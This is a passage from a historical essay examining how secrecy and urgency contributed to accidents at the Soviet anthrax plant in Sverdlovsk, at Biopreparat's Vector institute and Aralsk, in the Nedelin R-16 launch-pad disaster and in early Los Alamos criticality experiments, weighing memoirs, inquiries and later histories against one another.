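Englund's article also raised the possibility that Soviet scientists had made the bacterium more dangerous. A team at Los Alamos had found four strains of anthrax in tissue from 11 victims, and its leader, Paul Jackson, said the bacteria could easily have been made resistant to antibiotics. Nobody could properly test whether they had been altered until scientists could read most of a genome from badly damaged DNA.

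Sahl, Pearson and colleagues sequenced the anthrax bacterium from preserved tissue from two victims in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016). Only about 1.2% of the DNA they read belonged to the bacterium, but this was enough to cover nearly all of its genome and compare it with 193 known strains. They found no mutations linked to antibiotic resistance and no traces of genetic engineering. Its closest relatives were two vaccine strains from Asia, and it looked like a strain that occurs naturally in Russia.

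The researchers found no mixture of strains in either specimen, but the other victims' samples held too little DNA for the same analysis, so a mixture remains possible. The result makes an engineered weapon unlikely, but it does not help distinguish a leak from contaminated meat, since a natural strain fits both. The case for a leak still depends on the victims' locations, the dates and the wind direction.

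### The fault inside the building

Meselson and colleagues ended their 1994 paper by noting that nobody yet knew what Compound 19 had been doing or what caused the release. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research. American intelligence analysts thought the release was much larger, and one US report had put it at up to ten kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the American germ-weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The map could not settle the disagreement, because calculating the quantity of spores from the deaths requires knowing how infectious the spores were, and estimates of that varied widely. An American diplomat told The Moscow Times in 1994 that the treaty violation was still an open issue.

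The most detailed account of the fault is in *Biohazard*, the memoir of Alibek, a former senior official of Biopreparat. Biopreparat was a secret Soviet germ-weapons organisation known mainly from defectors and memoirs. Alibek describes Compound 19 as a weapons plant that worked around the clock in three shifts. By his account, a technician removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note that it needed replacing. The supervisor, in a hurry to get home, did not record this in the logbook. The next shift saw nothing unusual in the log and started the machines, and nobody noticed the missing filter for several hours.

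Alibek, who was working in Siberia at the time, says he learned the story from people who had been at the plant and from officers in charge of the clean-up. Years later a colleague introduced the supervisor to him as the man responsible, and the supervisor blushed and refused to speak.

Parts of Alibek's account conflict with the evidence from the city. He dates the leak to the night of Friday 30 March, on the word of another scientist, and suggests that the KGB altered the medical records. But evidence from the reservists' families shows that the reservists did not arrive until the following Monday. He also says that nearly all the night workers at a ceramics factory across the street died within a week. The factory was further south, beyond a residential district, and 18 of its roughly 1,500 daytime employees appear among the team's 77 patients. Alibek might still be right about the filter,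 but these errors are a reason to want another source.

Other sources repeat the filter story, often relying on Alibek. Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* took it from an interview with him. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* also blames missing filters, and the version in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* closely matches Alibek's. Sahl and colleagues wrote that workers had compromised the safety filters during routine maintenance, citing both Alibek and a 2012 history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg, Raymond Zilinskas and Jens Kuhn. The history is stronger evidence because Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet scientists over roughly ten years. It also blames the filters, but its account doesn't depend on the note, the logbook or the Friday night.

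Other accounts give different causes. Englund reported a story that a technician spilled anthrax material and switched on the ventilation in a panic, as well as claims of a small explosion. Meselson thought a spill or explosion less likely, though he called his evidence slim and said he did not know the cause. In a 1998 interview reproduced by the National Security Archive, the Russian general Valentin Yevstigneyev denied any leak and thought sabotage the most likely explanation. He said nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19.

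Nobody outside Russia can check these accounts against the plant's own records. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme's documents remain classified and that the officers who ran it have spoken only to deny its existence or purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme.

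If the filter story is true, the leak began with a careless handover between shifts, which could also happen in a private factory. The carelessness came from wanting to go home, not from the urgency of the mission. Running three shifts a day might have left too little time for maintenance, but Alibek doesn't say that it did. We can therefore learn little about state ownership from the cause of the leak, and much more from the cover-up.

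### What secrecy cost

Doctors lost time by mistaking some cases for heart attacks and others for pneumonia, according to Englund, although he quoted none of them. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak. By then, according to the case table in the 1994 paper, at least 21 people had died. Alibek says that the military knew of the missing filter within hours and told nobody in the city. If he is right, the hospitals could have started looking for anthrax before the first patient arrived.

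The false explanation did further damage after the diagnosis. At least 27 of the people who died first felt ill on 12 April or later. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them before symptoms appear, and the map shows that the people who needed them most were those who had been downwind on 2 April. But medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, which made sense if families had shared bad meat. This approach would have missed many people who had been exposed at work. We cannot know how many of the 27 a better warning would have saved. Starting in mid-April, the authorities did vaccinate about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the worst-affected district, so residents got some protection despite the false explanation.

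The government also withheld information from its own officials. Alibek reports that Yeltsin demanded entry to Compound 19 but the defence minister had him turned away. He also says the city's clean-up stirred up settled spores and infected more people. Meselson disputes this, citing the steady decline in cases and experiments showing that resuspended spores give a much lower dose than the original cloud. According to Alibek, the authorities also jailed several black-market traders for selling contaminated meat. A company might have lied about the leak, but it could not have seized hospital records or closed the city to investigators.

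The cover-up also held back medical evidence. Animal experiments in the 1950s had suggested that symptoms can appear weeks after spores are inhaled, but doctors abroad could not use the Sverdlovsk cases to check this in people while the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The length of the incubation period affects how long exposed people need to keep taking antibiotics.

Soviet officials could have warned their other laboratories while hiding the accident from the public, but Alibek says they told Biopreparat nothing formally. He pieced the story together from colleagues because he wanted to prevent a similar leak, and he later applied some of its lessons in the plants he ran. In 1981, he writes, the general in charge of the army's germ-weapons directorate, which included Compound 19, visited a Biopreparat plant and looked through the sealed windows into the containment area. The general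 joked that it was a lot of glass for so few germs, and that his own installations didn't need all that. A senior party official told him that with it he might have avoided what happened at Sverdlovsk.

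## Biopreparat, known from defectors and memoirs

The plant with the sealed windows belonged to Biopreparat, a Soviet agency whose main job was to develop germ weapons. Officially it was a civilian agency that made medicines and vaccines, and it did make some for Soviet customers and for export. It continued its weapons work for almost two decades after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning germ weapons. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a handful of people who worked there.

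### A civilian agency under army orders

The Soviet leadership expanded this work while its diplomats were agreeing to end it. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), which compares the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, traces the Soviet expansion to a secret 1971 decree by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and created Biopreparat by another secret decree in 1973.

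Some of the pressure came from scientists. According to Zilinskas, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's and concluded that only the promise of weapons would bring in enough money to catch up. Zilinskas quotes a possibly apocryphal remark in which Ovchinnikov says the party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

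Smithson estimates that the whole programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, some 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. Another 15,000 or so worked for the 15th Directorate, the branch of the Ministry of Defence that ran the military's own laboratories. Biopreparat formally answered to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but the 15th Directorate paid for it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work.

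Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, was an army colonel who never wore his uniform. He carried two identity documents, one describing him as a civilian employee and the other showing his rank. People at headquarters called the Ministry of Defence "the Customer". *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) found that institutes under the health and agriculture ministries also followed the 15th Directorate's instructions when they did weapons work.

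The Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and an open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Zilinskas calls this military side the larger and more important part of the programme. That is hard to reconcile with the staff figures, but those figures come largely from people on the civilian side.

Biopreparat is therefore an odd example of military drift, because the army controlled it from the start and the civilian label hid this. When one of the agency's institute directors defected in 1989, officials decided to destroy everything connected with secret work at his institute and make the institute civilian in fact as well as in name.

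### Three interested witnesses

That director was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. He asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris, and British officials debriefed him for years before a newspaper named him in 1994. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who had directed two plague-control institutes before joining Biopreparat, stayed in Russia and began publishing his recollections in 1995.

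All three had reasons to slant their accounts. Pasechnik needed a country to take him in. Alibek wrote his memoir to warn the West about germ weapons and went on to work in American biodefence, where a frightening Soviet programme made his knowledge more valuable. Domaradskij had promoted some of the programme's genetic research, so he had a scientific reputation to protect, and he also had to consider Russia's secrecy law.

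Alibek's production figures and weapons claims need the most care. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated annual Soviet production, although Smithson adds that American visitors to one plant in Kazakhstan found its capacity astonishing. Alibek also describes a 1988 meeting about arming the SS-18, a long-range missile, with disease agents. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude in their history, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises, that nobody ever completed or tested such a system. Both accounts could be true, since armies plan many weapons they never build, but the memoir alone gives a more alarming picture.

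Alibek's central claim has plenty of independent support. Pasechnik had already told the British about the programme before Alibek defected. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that the offensive work had lasted from 1946 until that March. British and American experts who visited Biopreparat sites saw equipment that did not fit the explanations they were given. Russian officials have since gone back to denying all of this.

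Later historians offer only limited confirmation of the defectors' accounts. The former Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed generally lacked clearance for high-level decisions and knew of them only from what army colleagues had let slip. Smithson is a stronger source on buildings and equipment, because she visited 16 former weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists. But she often cites Alibek's book for the chain of command and individual accidents, so her agreement with him is not always independent confirmation. She also makes errors, such as dating the Sverdlovsk outbreak to 1971 in one passage.

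### Working without knowing

A new scientist usually arrived expecting ordinary research on bacteria or viruses. Smithson describes four levels of access. Newcomers were told nothing about weapons, and thought it strange that they could not talk to people in neighbouring laboratories. At the second level, scientists learned of a weapons programme but were told it was only a defence against an American one. At the third they learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they learned about particular weapons. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute.

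Officials also gave every secret activity a cover story, called a "legend". Biopreparat's legend was Problem 5, a real secret Soviet programme to defend against germ attacks. According to Zilinskas, if a local official grew curious about an institute, staff told him that its work was defensive and therefore secret. Problem 5 used a code number for each microbe. Most of the institutes' scientists did not know they were part of Problem 5, so directors sometimes spent hours translating their orders into language the scientists could follow.

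These arrangements prevented the overlapping attention that kept aircraft carriers safe. A scientist who could not discuss work with the next laboratory could not easily warn it about a faulty seal or learn that it had the same one. Doctors in a nearby town could not prepare for an accident at a plant whose real work they did not know. Both points are inferences from the rules, because no published records show how often a warning failed to get through.

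The Soviet Union kept the programme more secret because it was breaking the treaty. Zilinskas says that the programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons, which were legal. The treaty had no inspectors to evade, but the Soviet Union could hardly invite foreign scientists to look around or comment on its safety. It also published almost nothing about its defensive research, even though the treaty allowed that research. The army, the KGB and a secret interagency council oversaw Biopreparat, but they all had a stake in the weapons, so none was independent.

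Foreign experts first visited Biopreparat in 1991. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had approved a plan to show them only sites that staff had scrubbed beforehand. Employees hid evidence and memorised cover stories. The visitors were looking for weapons, so their visits were a poor substitute for a safety inspection.

Staff also could not check the reason for the hurry. KGB officers told weapons scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US government may have strengthened this false belief with a secret disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which hinted at a hidden American programme. Managers then pushed scientists to work long hours to outdo the Americans.

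Some information still spread informally, and Alibek writes that he could learn more in a smoking break than from a month of memos. But people had good reason to be careful about passing on bad news. When Pasechnik defected by not coming home from a trip, Alibek reported it at once. His superior denied ever hearing about the trip, and a minister warned that somebody would have to be the scapegoat. Gorbachev, then the Soviet leader, ordered no punishments in the end, but a manager who had seen those reactions might well have hesitated to report a leak.

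### Sites that took containment seriously

Biopreparat did have safety measures. Smithson lists sealed suites with airlocks and negative air pressure, which keeps air from flowing out, along with air-supplied suits, filters, safety showers, waste-treatment plants and isolation wards. Scientists were vaccinated before working with dangerous microbes. She rates Soviet biosafety as "Advanced but accidents still occurred". Her rating draws on what she saw at the sites, so it doesn't depend on Alibek's account, but it is better evidence about equipment than about daily habits.

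Officials also considered location. The Leningrad institute could not keep highly dangerous microbes within the city, and Alibek ruled out one test site because it was too near Moscow. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of an army germ-weapons institute, had unknowingly carried plague to Moscow when he went there to report on a vaccine. Zilinskas says that Berlin and two people he infected there died. The authorities contained the outbreak and moved the institute to an island in a distant lake. These precautions protected Moscow better than the provinces, since Compound 19 stayed in Sverdlovsk.

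Good containment could even expose the programme. The British and American visitors noticed that some laboratories had far more of it than the work their hosts described could need. The Soviet Union might have built plainer laboratories at these sites if it had cared only about its cover story.

Iraq's germ-weapons programme is a useful comparison because it was also secret and state-run, though it had only about 500 staff. One of its leaders had scientists practise with safer substitutes before handling dangerous microbes. Yet United Nations inspectors were amazed to find that Iraq had produced its weapons in buildings without physical containment. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who directed the work, told him that staff had been exposed. Smithson rates Iraqi biosafety as "Rudimentary to moderate".

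Secrecy and state ownership cannot explain that difference, since both programmes had them. Money and scientific experience probably explain more of it, and the crash production effort that Iraq's leaders ordered in 1990 may too. We cannot tell which programme had more accidents per worker, because nobody has a reliable count for either.

### The death of Nikolai Ustinov

In the spring of 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Biopreparat's virus institute Vector in Siberia, pricked himself with a contaminated needle while injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus, a close relative of Ebola. In Smithson's account, he was wearing two pairs of thin gloves instead of the thick mitts that staff normally used with animals. She writes that he was working in a BSL-3 suite, one level below what American standards would require for Marburg, but Soviet institutes numbered their containment zones differently,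 so the label may be misleading.

Her account of the accident cites only Alibek, and it conflicts with his in two places. She dates the accident to May, but in his account the message announcing Ustinov's death arrived on 30 April. She also says Ustinov died because Vector had no antiserum, a treatment made from the blood of immune animals or people. Alibek says doctors brought some early in the first week and that, as everyone expected, it was useless. Nobody can say whether an immediate dose would have helped, but a laboratory working with Marburg should have kept whatever treatment existed on hand.

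*Germs* (Harmon 2002), a review of a book of that name by American journalists, tells essentially the same story, with the detail that Ustinov recorded his own decline in a journal. The review cannot confirm the account unless the book had its own source. Alibek followed the illness from Moscow through coded messages, so he saw how headquarters responded but learned what happened in the laboratory second-hand.

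The Ministry of Health and the KGB investigated and concluded that Ustinov was mainly at fault because he had not followed the safety rules. If he wore the wrong gloves, he did break the rules, but the finding does not explain why an experienced scientist would do this or whether his colleagues did the same. Witnesses disagreed about whether Ustinov complained of a heavy workload during his illness. Alibek suspects that people at Vector exaggerated his anger to send Moscow a protest that nobody dared make openly. We can't use the reported complaint as evidence that overwork caused the accident, but if Alibek is right, the staff had no safe way to say they were overworked.

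Regulations barred anyone from circulating reports of accidents. Headquarters urgently ordered managers at sites around the country to improve containment and report progress within ten days. As after the 1979 leak, the orders did not mention the accident that prompted them. News of the death travelled quickly by word of mouth, so many staff could probably guess the reason. But a general order to improve containment is a poor way to tell people which gloves to wear or what to do after a needle injury.

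A pathologist on Ustinov's autopsy team then pricked himself with a syringe and caught the virus too. Biopreparat's leaders never received official word of what became of him, but Alibek learned informally that he had died. The pathologist must have known how Ustinov had been infected, so secrecy cannot explain the second accident. It may show how hard it is to work safely with needles and such a virus.

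Scientists found that the virus from Ustinov's body was more powerful than the original, and headquarters ordered them to switch to it. They named it "Variant U" after him.

In late 1989 Vector asked to test it. Vector's construction was far behind the schedule in Gorbachev's decree, and its test chambers were not ready. Alibek instead chose a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that had never tested viruses. Its director, Gennady Lepyoshkin, told him the plan was too dangerous. Alibek writes that he respected this opinion but overruled it: "It has to be done, so do it."

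This exchange is the best evidence of mission urgency in the Biopreparat story. The plant director gave a clear warning, and a superior who understood it put the programme first. The tests went ahead, and Alibek describes them as a success. He is the only source for the exchange, but he is admitting a fault of his own, which makes it more believable than his descriptions of other people's mistakes. A commercial laboratory behind schedule might also have overruled its plant director, but the director could have resigned and taken his concern to a regulator or a newspaper. In Smithson's account, Soviet weapons scientists felt they could not leave without extreme consequences.

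### Smallpox at Aralsk

The other accident happened before Biopreparat existed, and the Ministry of Defence was responsible. Smithson attributes a 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, to an outdoor test on Vozrozhdeniye Island. Zilinskas explains that the wind carried the virus to a research ship, where it infected a scientist who brought the disease home.

Zilinskas dates the outbreak to 1972, but the usual date is 1971. Smithson's date comes from an earlier study that Zilinskas wrote with Jonathan Tucker. Zilinskas also says that the scientist infected 11 other people, five of whom died, while other accounts generally give ten cases and three deaths.

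Alibek is not the only source linking the deaths to the test. In 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test on the island had caused them. He had spent years defending the contaminated-meat explanation for Sverdlovsk, so he had no obvious reason to invent this. He said the ship had sailed into a forbidden zone around the island. The crew could not have known the real reason for the ban, and sailors may take an unexplained rule less seriously than one they understand. The military's records remain closed, so outsiders cannot check the details of the test.

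The Soviet Union also concealed natural outbreaks. Zilinskas notes that it did not report its cholera outbreaks of the 1960s and 1970s to the World Health Organization, because it regarded cholera as a disease of poor countries. It may therefore have kept silent about Aralsk partly out of national pride, as well as to protect a weapons programme.

The outbreaks at Aralsk and Sverdlovsk became known because people in ordinary towns fell ill. Ustinov's infection stayed within Vector and the medical team that dealt with it, and the West learned the details because an official from headquarters defected. Zilinskas knew of no such witness from the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories, so a scientist could have died there of a laboratory infection without anyone outside knowing.

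## The Nedelin rocket disaster, known from a secret inquiry and its survivors

On 24 October 1960 a new Soviet missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur, the rocket range in Kazakhstan. It killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's missile forces, and more than seventy other people. The government lied about the accident for over 28 years, but a commission from Moscow reached the pad the next morning to investigate. The investigators had far better evidence than anyone has for the accidents in Biopreparat. A cameraman had filmed the fire, and a general in the control bunker had ordered his men not to touch the main panel, to preserve the switch positions. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* combines documents on the accident with witnesses' memories and is the fullest source for the order of events.

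### A launch date moved forward

The Soviet Union already had one missile that could reach the United States, but crews had to fill it with liquid oxygen just before launch, which gave an enemy time to destroy it. The R-16 could stand fuelled for several days. But its propellants ate away at seals and ignited as soon as they mixed, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*.

Boris Chertok writes in *Rockets and People*, his history of the Soviet rocket programme, that the first launch was originally planned for July 1961, and that work was ahead of schedule when Nedelin decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. This cut about eight months from the plan. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which retells his account, adds that exhausted workers took shortcuts because of the rush. Chertok worked for a rival of Mikhail Yangel,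 the R-16's chief designer, so he had little reason to be kind about the project. But RussianSpaceWeb reports that engineers were still testing the engine units on the ground in August 1960, which suggests an autumn launch was hasty even if Chertok was biased.

Nedelin and Yangel hoped to present the launch to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as a gift for the anniversary. Khrushchev was impatient for the missile, but the two men running the project evidently created some of the pressure themselves. In September Yangel sent the first missile to Baikonur with many technical problems unsolved. A state commission, the temporary body of senior officials that supervised the tests, met there on 3 October and set the launch for 23 October. Nedelin chaired the commission, and Yangel was one of his deputies.

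### Two days on the pad

Crews put the missile on its pad on 21 October and fuelled it on the 23rd. The safety rules required everyone without an essential task to leave before fuelling, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. The crew then found propellant leaking at more than 140 drops a minute. Managers judged the leak acceptable and told soldiers from a chemical unit to contain it.

Technicians then sent a command to break thin seals in the missile's second stage, but a defective control panel broke seals in the first stage instead. Minutes later, small explosive charges on the valves of one engine went off by themselves, and the device that distributed electrical power failed. With the first-stage seals broken, the missile could stay fuelled on the pad for no more than two days.

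Konstantin Gerchik, the general in charge of the range, later said that his team proposed draining and removing the missile, but that their superiors refused. According to some reports, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also blames him for the refusal. Draining would not have been easy, because the launch team had no procedure for it. It would also have meant giving up the missile, which the corrosive propellants would have left unfit for another attempt, and probably missing the anniversary.

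That evening, workers began replacing the valves and the distributor while the missile was still fuelled. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* reports that the Soviet magazine Ogonyok, which published the first official account in 1989, said workers also removed hatches and did welding, and called this "one of the gravest violations of safety precautions". RussianSpaceWeb does not mention welding, but it agrees that workers replaced parts on the fuelled missile.

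On the 24th the engineers no longer trusted the control panel, so they broke the second-stage seals by hand, using a separate power supply. According to an account from the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, they did this about an hour before the accident, after earlier operations had removed every lock that would have stopped the second-stage engine from starting.

The state commission had gathered to watch from a control station 800 metres away. When the launch was delayed by another half hour, Nedelin had himself driven to the pad to find out why, and his subordinates followed. He sat on a chair less than 20 metres from the missile. By evening about 250 people were around the missile.

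One device on the missile issued commands in a fixed order, like the timer on a washing machine. Earlier tests had left it in its post-launch position. Someone in the bunker noticed and, after a brief exchange with a colleague, turned it back to zero. As it turned, it issued a command that opened a valve in the second stage, a backup meant for use in flight. The batteries were already on and the seals broken, so the engine started at 18:45, half an hour before the planned launch.

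The flame burned into the first stage below. More than 120 tonnes of propellant caught fire, according to Russia's Emergencies Ministry. People on the service platforms had nowhere to go, and those on the ground ran over melting tar and into the perimeter fence.

### Who could have stopped the launch

Gerchik had the clearest duty to evacuate the pad. But he and the officer in charge of testing the R-16 answered to Nedelin and did not feel able to enforce the rules in front of him. Gerchik instead ordered the chair for Nedelin. Yangel could have objected as technical manager, but he had stayed on the pad too, and he badly wanted to show Khrushchev what his bureau could do. No one else on the state commission was an independent overseer, since the other members came from the ministries and design bureaus that were building the missile and from the forces that would use it.

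Some engineers had doubts. Minutes before the explosion, a general invited Yangel and Iosifiyan, a leading electrical engineer, to take a cigarette break. Iosifiyan persuaded a colleague who did not smoke to come along. According to Chertok, the two hoped to talk Yangel into another delay. They were all outside the launch complex when the missile exploded, and all survived. Iosifiyan seems to have thought his best chance of getting a delay was to speak privately to the chief designer, out of the marshal's hearing, whereas any deck sailor on the carriers that Rochlin's team studied could halt flying himself.

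Nedelin's presence also drew people to the pad. Evgeniy Ostashev, who tested a different missile, came to get Nedelin's signature on some paperwork and died there. But by one account, the engineer with the only complete electrical diagram of the missile on the pad was not allowed through to the technicians who needed it.

Only two of these decisions, letting so many people stay and repairing a fuelled missile, clearly broke safety rules. Accepting the leak, overlapping the tests with the launch preparations and switching on the batteries early were judgments made under pressure. They resemble the normalisation of deviance, except that these managers accepted a fault in the missile within two days rather than over years, as the engineers Vaughan studied did with theirs.

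### Pressure or a faulty circuit

In their final report, the investigators identified the direct cause as "shortcomings in the design of the control system", which allowed the valve to open during preparations. Earlier tests had missed the flaw. The investigators added that the crew would have avoided the fire if they had reset the device before switching on the missile's own power. They also found that managers had been too confident in the missile and had made decisions without thorough analysis.

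The inquiry conclusions that RussianSpaceWeb reproduces mention neither the anniversary nor the Kremlin. Yet eyewitnesses say Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin on the day of the accident, possibly from Khrushchev, asking when the R-16 would fly. Leonid Brezhnev, then the formal head of state and later the Soviet leader, led the inquiry. Its members included the first deputy defence minister and the head of the committee that oversaw the missile industry. To blame the deadline, they would have had to criticise their superiors and perhaps themselves. In 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made it much safer to print such criticism, the magazine Ogonyok blamed the race with the Americans.

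Without the hurry, the missile would still have had the flaw. More testing might have found it, though the earlier tests had not. A relaxed crew could also have reset the device in the same wrong order, but the hurry made that more likely because several tests and launch operations were going on at once. One source says, though, that the crew switched the batteries on early because they were worried about the cold. The two-day limit came from a broken seal rather than the 7 November date, although managers who cared less about that date could have given up the missile.

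The deaths are easier to explain than the ignition, because nobody would have died if the pad had been empty when the second stage fired. In December 1960 an American Titan I missile blew up as crews lowered it into its silo in California, and nobody was hurt. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* notes that the US Air Force limited who could be near fuelled rockets, and that Soviet standards were far more lax. One accident without injuries, whether through luck or good management, is little evidence about the American programme as a whole. But both missiles belonged to armed forces racing each other, so neither state ownership nor urgency alone can explain why the Soviet explosion killed dozens of people and the American one killed nobody.

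Urgency is a good explanation for why the repair crew were beside a fuelled missile, since their superiors would not give it up, but a poor one for why the spectators were there. Marshal Nedelin, watching from a chair, did not speed up the repair. Some veterans thought he distracted the crew, though his closest associates saw his decision to go as dedication. Many of the other spectators were there because he was, out of deference to his rank. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, propose that the main factor was a systemic flaw in safety management produced by cultural and political values. That explanation covers both the deadline pressure and the deference, but a single accident can't show how much each contributed.

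### Counting the dead

Russia's official death toll is 78, which a state commission reached in 1994 by adding four people who died in hospital to 74 who died at the site. RussianSpaceWeb counts 92, mainly because it includes more deaths among the injured. It starts from the same 74, whose names appear on a list that the range's acting commander signed within days of the fire. It then adds 16 deaths among the 49 injured over the following months, and two soldiers whose bodies were found outside the perimeter after he had submitted the list.

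Chertok's figure of 126 is harder to explain. He or his source may have counted the injured as dead, but this is only a guess based on the list's 74 dead and 49 injured, which add up to 123. RussianSpaceWeb's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. It reports that 84 soldiers and officers lie in the mass grave at Baikonur, yet it counts only 74 military dead, some of whom were buried at home. The fire left most bodies unrecognisable, and probably no one had a full list of the crowd, which should not have been there. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150 deaths.

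Death tolls from the years of secrecy are less reliable. In 1989 the Soviet government put the toll at 54. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, reportedly put it at 300, more than the number of people thought to have been near the missile.

### The plane crash

The day after the explosion, TASS announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash. Officials advised the other victims' families to say the same about their relatives. Even at Baikonur, a town closed to outsiders, the mass grave had no memorial for three years.

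When buses brought the first survivors to the hospital, officials refused to tell the doctors which "secret" chemical had poisoned the patients until the doctors had demanded it several times. Unlike the doctors in Sverdlovsk, these doctors at least knew what to ask, and they were in the same military town as the people who had the answer.

The CIA had no evidence for the Soviet cover story of an air crash on 24 October, but it did have evidence, probably from intercepted signals, of a long and unsuccessful attempt to launch a missile on the 23rd and 24th. Another source had picked up a possible explosion near the Aral Sea. In the following week, flights between Baikonur and Dnepropetrovsk, a city with a major missile factory, reached the highest level the agency had ever seen. That December, an Italian news agency reported that a rocket explosion had killed 100 people.

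The cover story did hide some details. A secret CIA report of 1965 still did not firmly identify the missile that had exploded, though a footnote contained the correct guess. Informants told the agency about an experimental nuclear engine that did not exist, and James Oberg, an American specialist on the Soviet space programme, thought for years that the rocket had been bound for Mars. American analysts also learned to read obituaries for signs of accidents. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Digest* (1965) raised the possibility of another missile disaster after two Soviet officials died suddenly.

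### What changed before the next launch

Brezhnev told the staff at Baikonur that the commission did not intend to punish anybody. "All guilty had been punished already," he reportedly said, but at least one man, I. A. Doroshenko, seems to have been held to account. Leniency fits the IAEA's later advice against punishments that make staff hide their errors. It was also convenient, because nobody had to ask what the survivors' superiors in Moscow had done. Nedelin and Boris Konoplev, whose bureau had designed the faulty control system, were both dead.

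The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. It still wanted to move quickly, with the damaged pad repaired within 10 to 15 days so that flights could resume in November 1960. But the R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961, partly because so many of the people working on it had died. The CIA recorded that flight as a failure, while other accounts call it a success. The missile entered service in November 1961, only four months after the date once planned for its first launch, so a commander looking at the dates could have concluded that rushing had worked.

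The specific lesson probably did reach the engineers who had to make the repair, despite the secrecy, because they worked for the government that held the report. The investigators had identified the circuit and the mistaken sequence, and the Soviet Union went on to deploy about 200 R-16s, which served until 1976.

There is less sign that the rocket forces learned the broader lesson about keeping people away from fuelled rockets. On 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the Nedelin disaster, another accident at Baikonur killed people working on a different missile, the R-9. The R-9 came from another design bureau, so the accident doesn't show that the R-16's repairs had failed. The range has since avoided launching on 24 October to honour the dead, but this doesn't make work on other days safer.

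A more telling case is the rocket that exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, in 1980, killing 48 people and injuring 87. Fuelling needs a crew, and the rocket's very good record may have made everyone less careful. But it is hard to see why so many people had to be there, twenty years after a fire on a crowded pad killed the commander of the missile forces.

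## US nuclear weapons laboratories, known from official investigations

When something goes badly wrong at an American nuclear weapons site, the Department of Energy usually appoints investigators and publishes their findings. Outsiders can therefore ask who knew about the danger beforehand, which they could hardly do for Compound 19 or Vector. The evidence is fairly clear for three episodes involving Los Alamos between 1945 and 2014, and in all three somebody at the laboratory knew.

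### Two deaths from experiments done by hand

During the war, physicists at Los Alamos tested how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction by placing metal around it by hand to reflect neutrons back into it. On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist working with only a guard present, dropped a metal block onto the assembly, and the resulting burst of radiation killed him within a month.

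On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same piece of plutonium. He was holding a metal shell slightly open with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. According to the Nuclear Museum, he died nine days later, and the radiation may have contributed to the deaths of some of the onlookers years afterwards. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), a catalogue of such events around the world, includes both accidents.

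Daghlian's mistake was to work alone, and after his death the laboratory required at least two people for such experiments. Slotin had several people with him, but he had left out the spacers meant to stop the shell from closing. He had done this many times in front of colleagues. The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly told him he would be dead within a year if he carried on, but nobody with authority stopped him.

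Wartime urgency explains why the laboratory began doing these experiments by hand, but Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and the method had become a habit by the time of Slotin's, nine months later. Secrecy had little to do with either death, since both men understood the hazard as well as anyone alive. Profit was not a cause, because the University of California ran the laboratory for the Army and had no shareholders.

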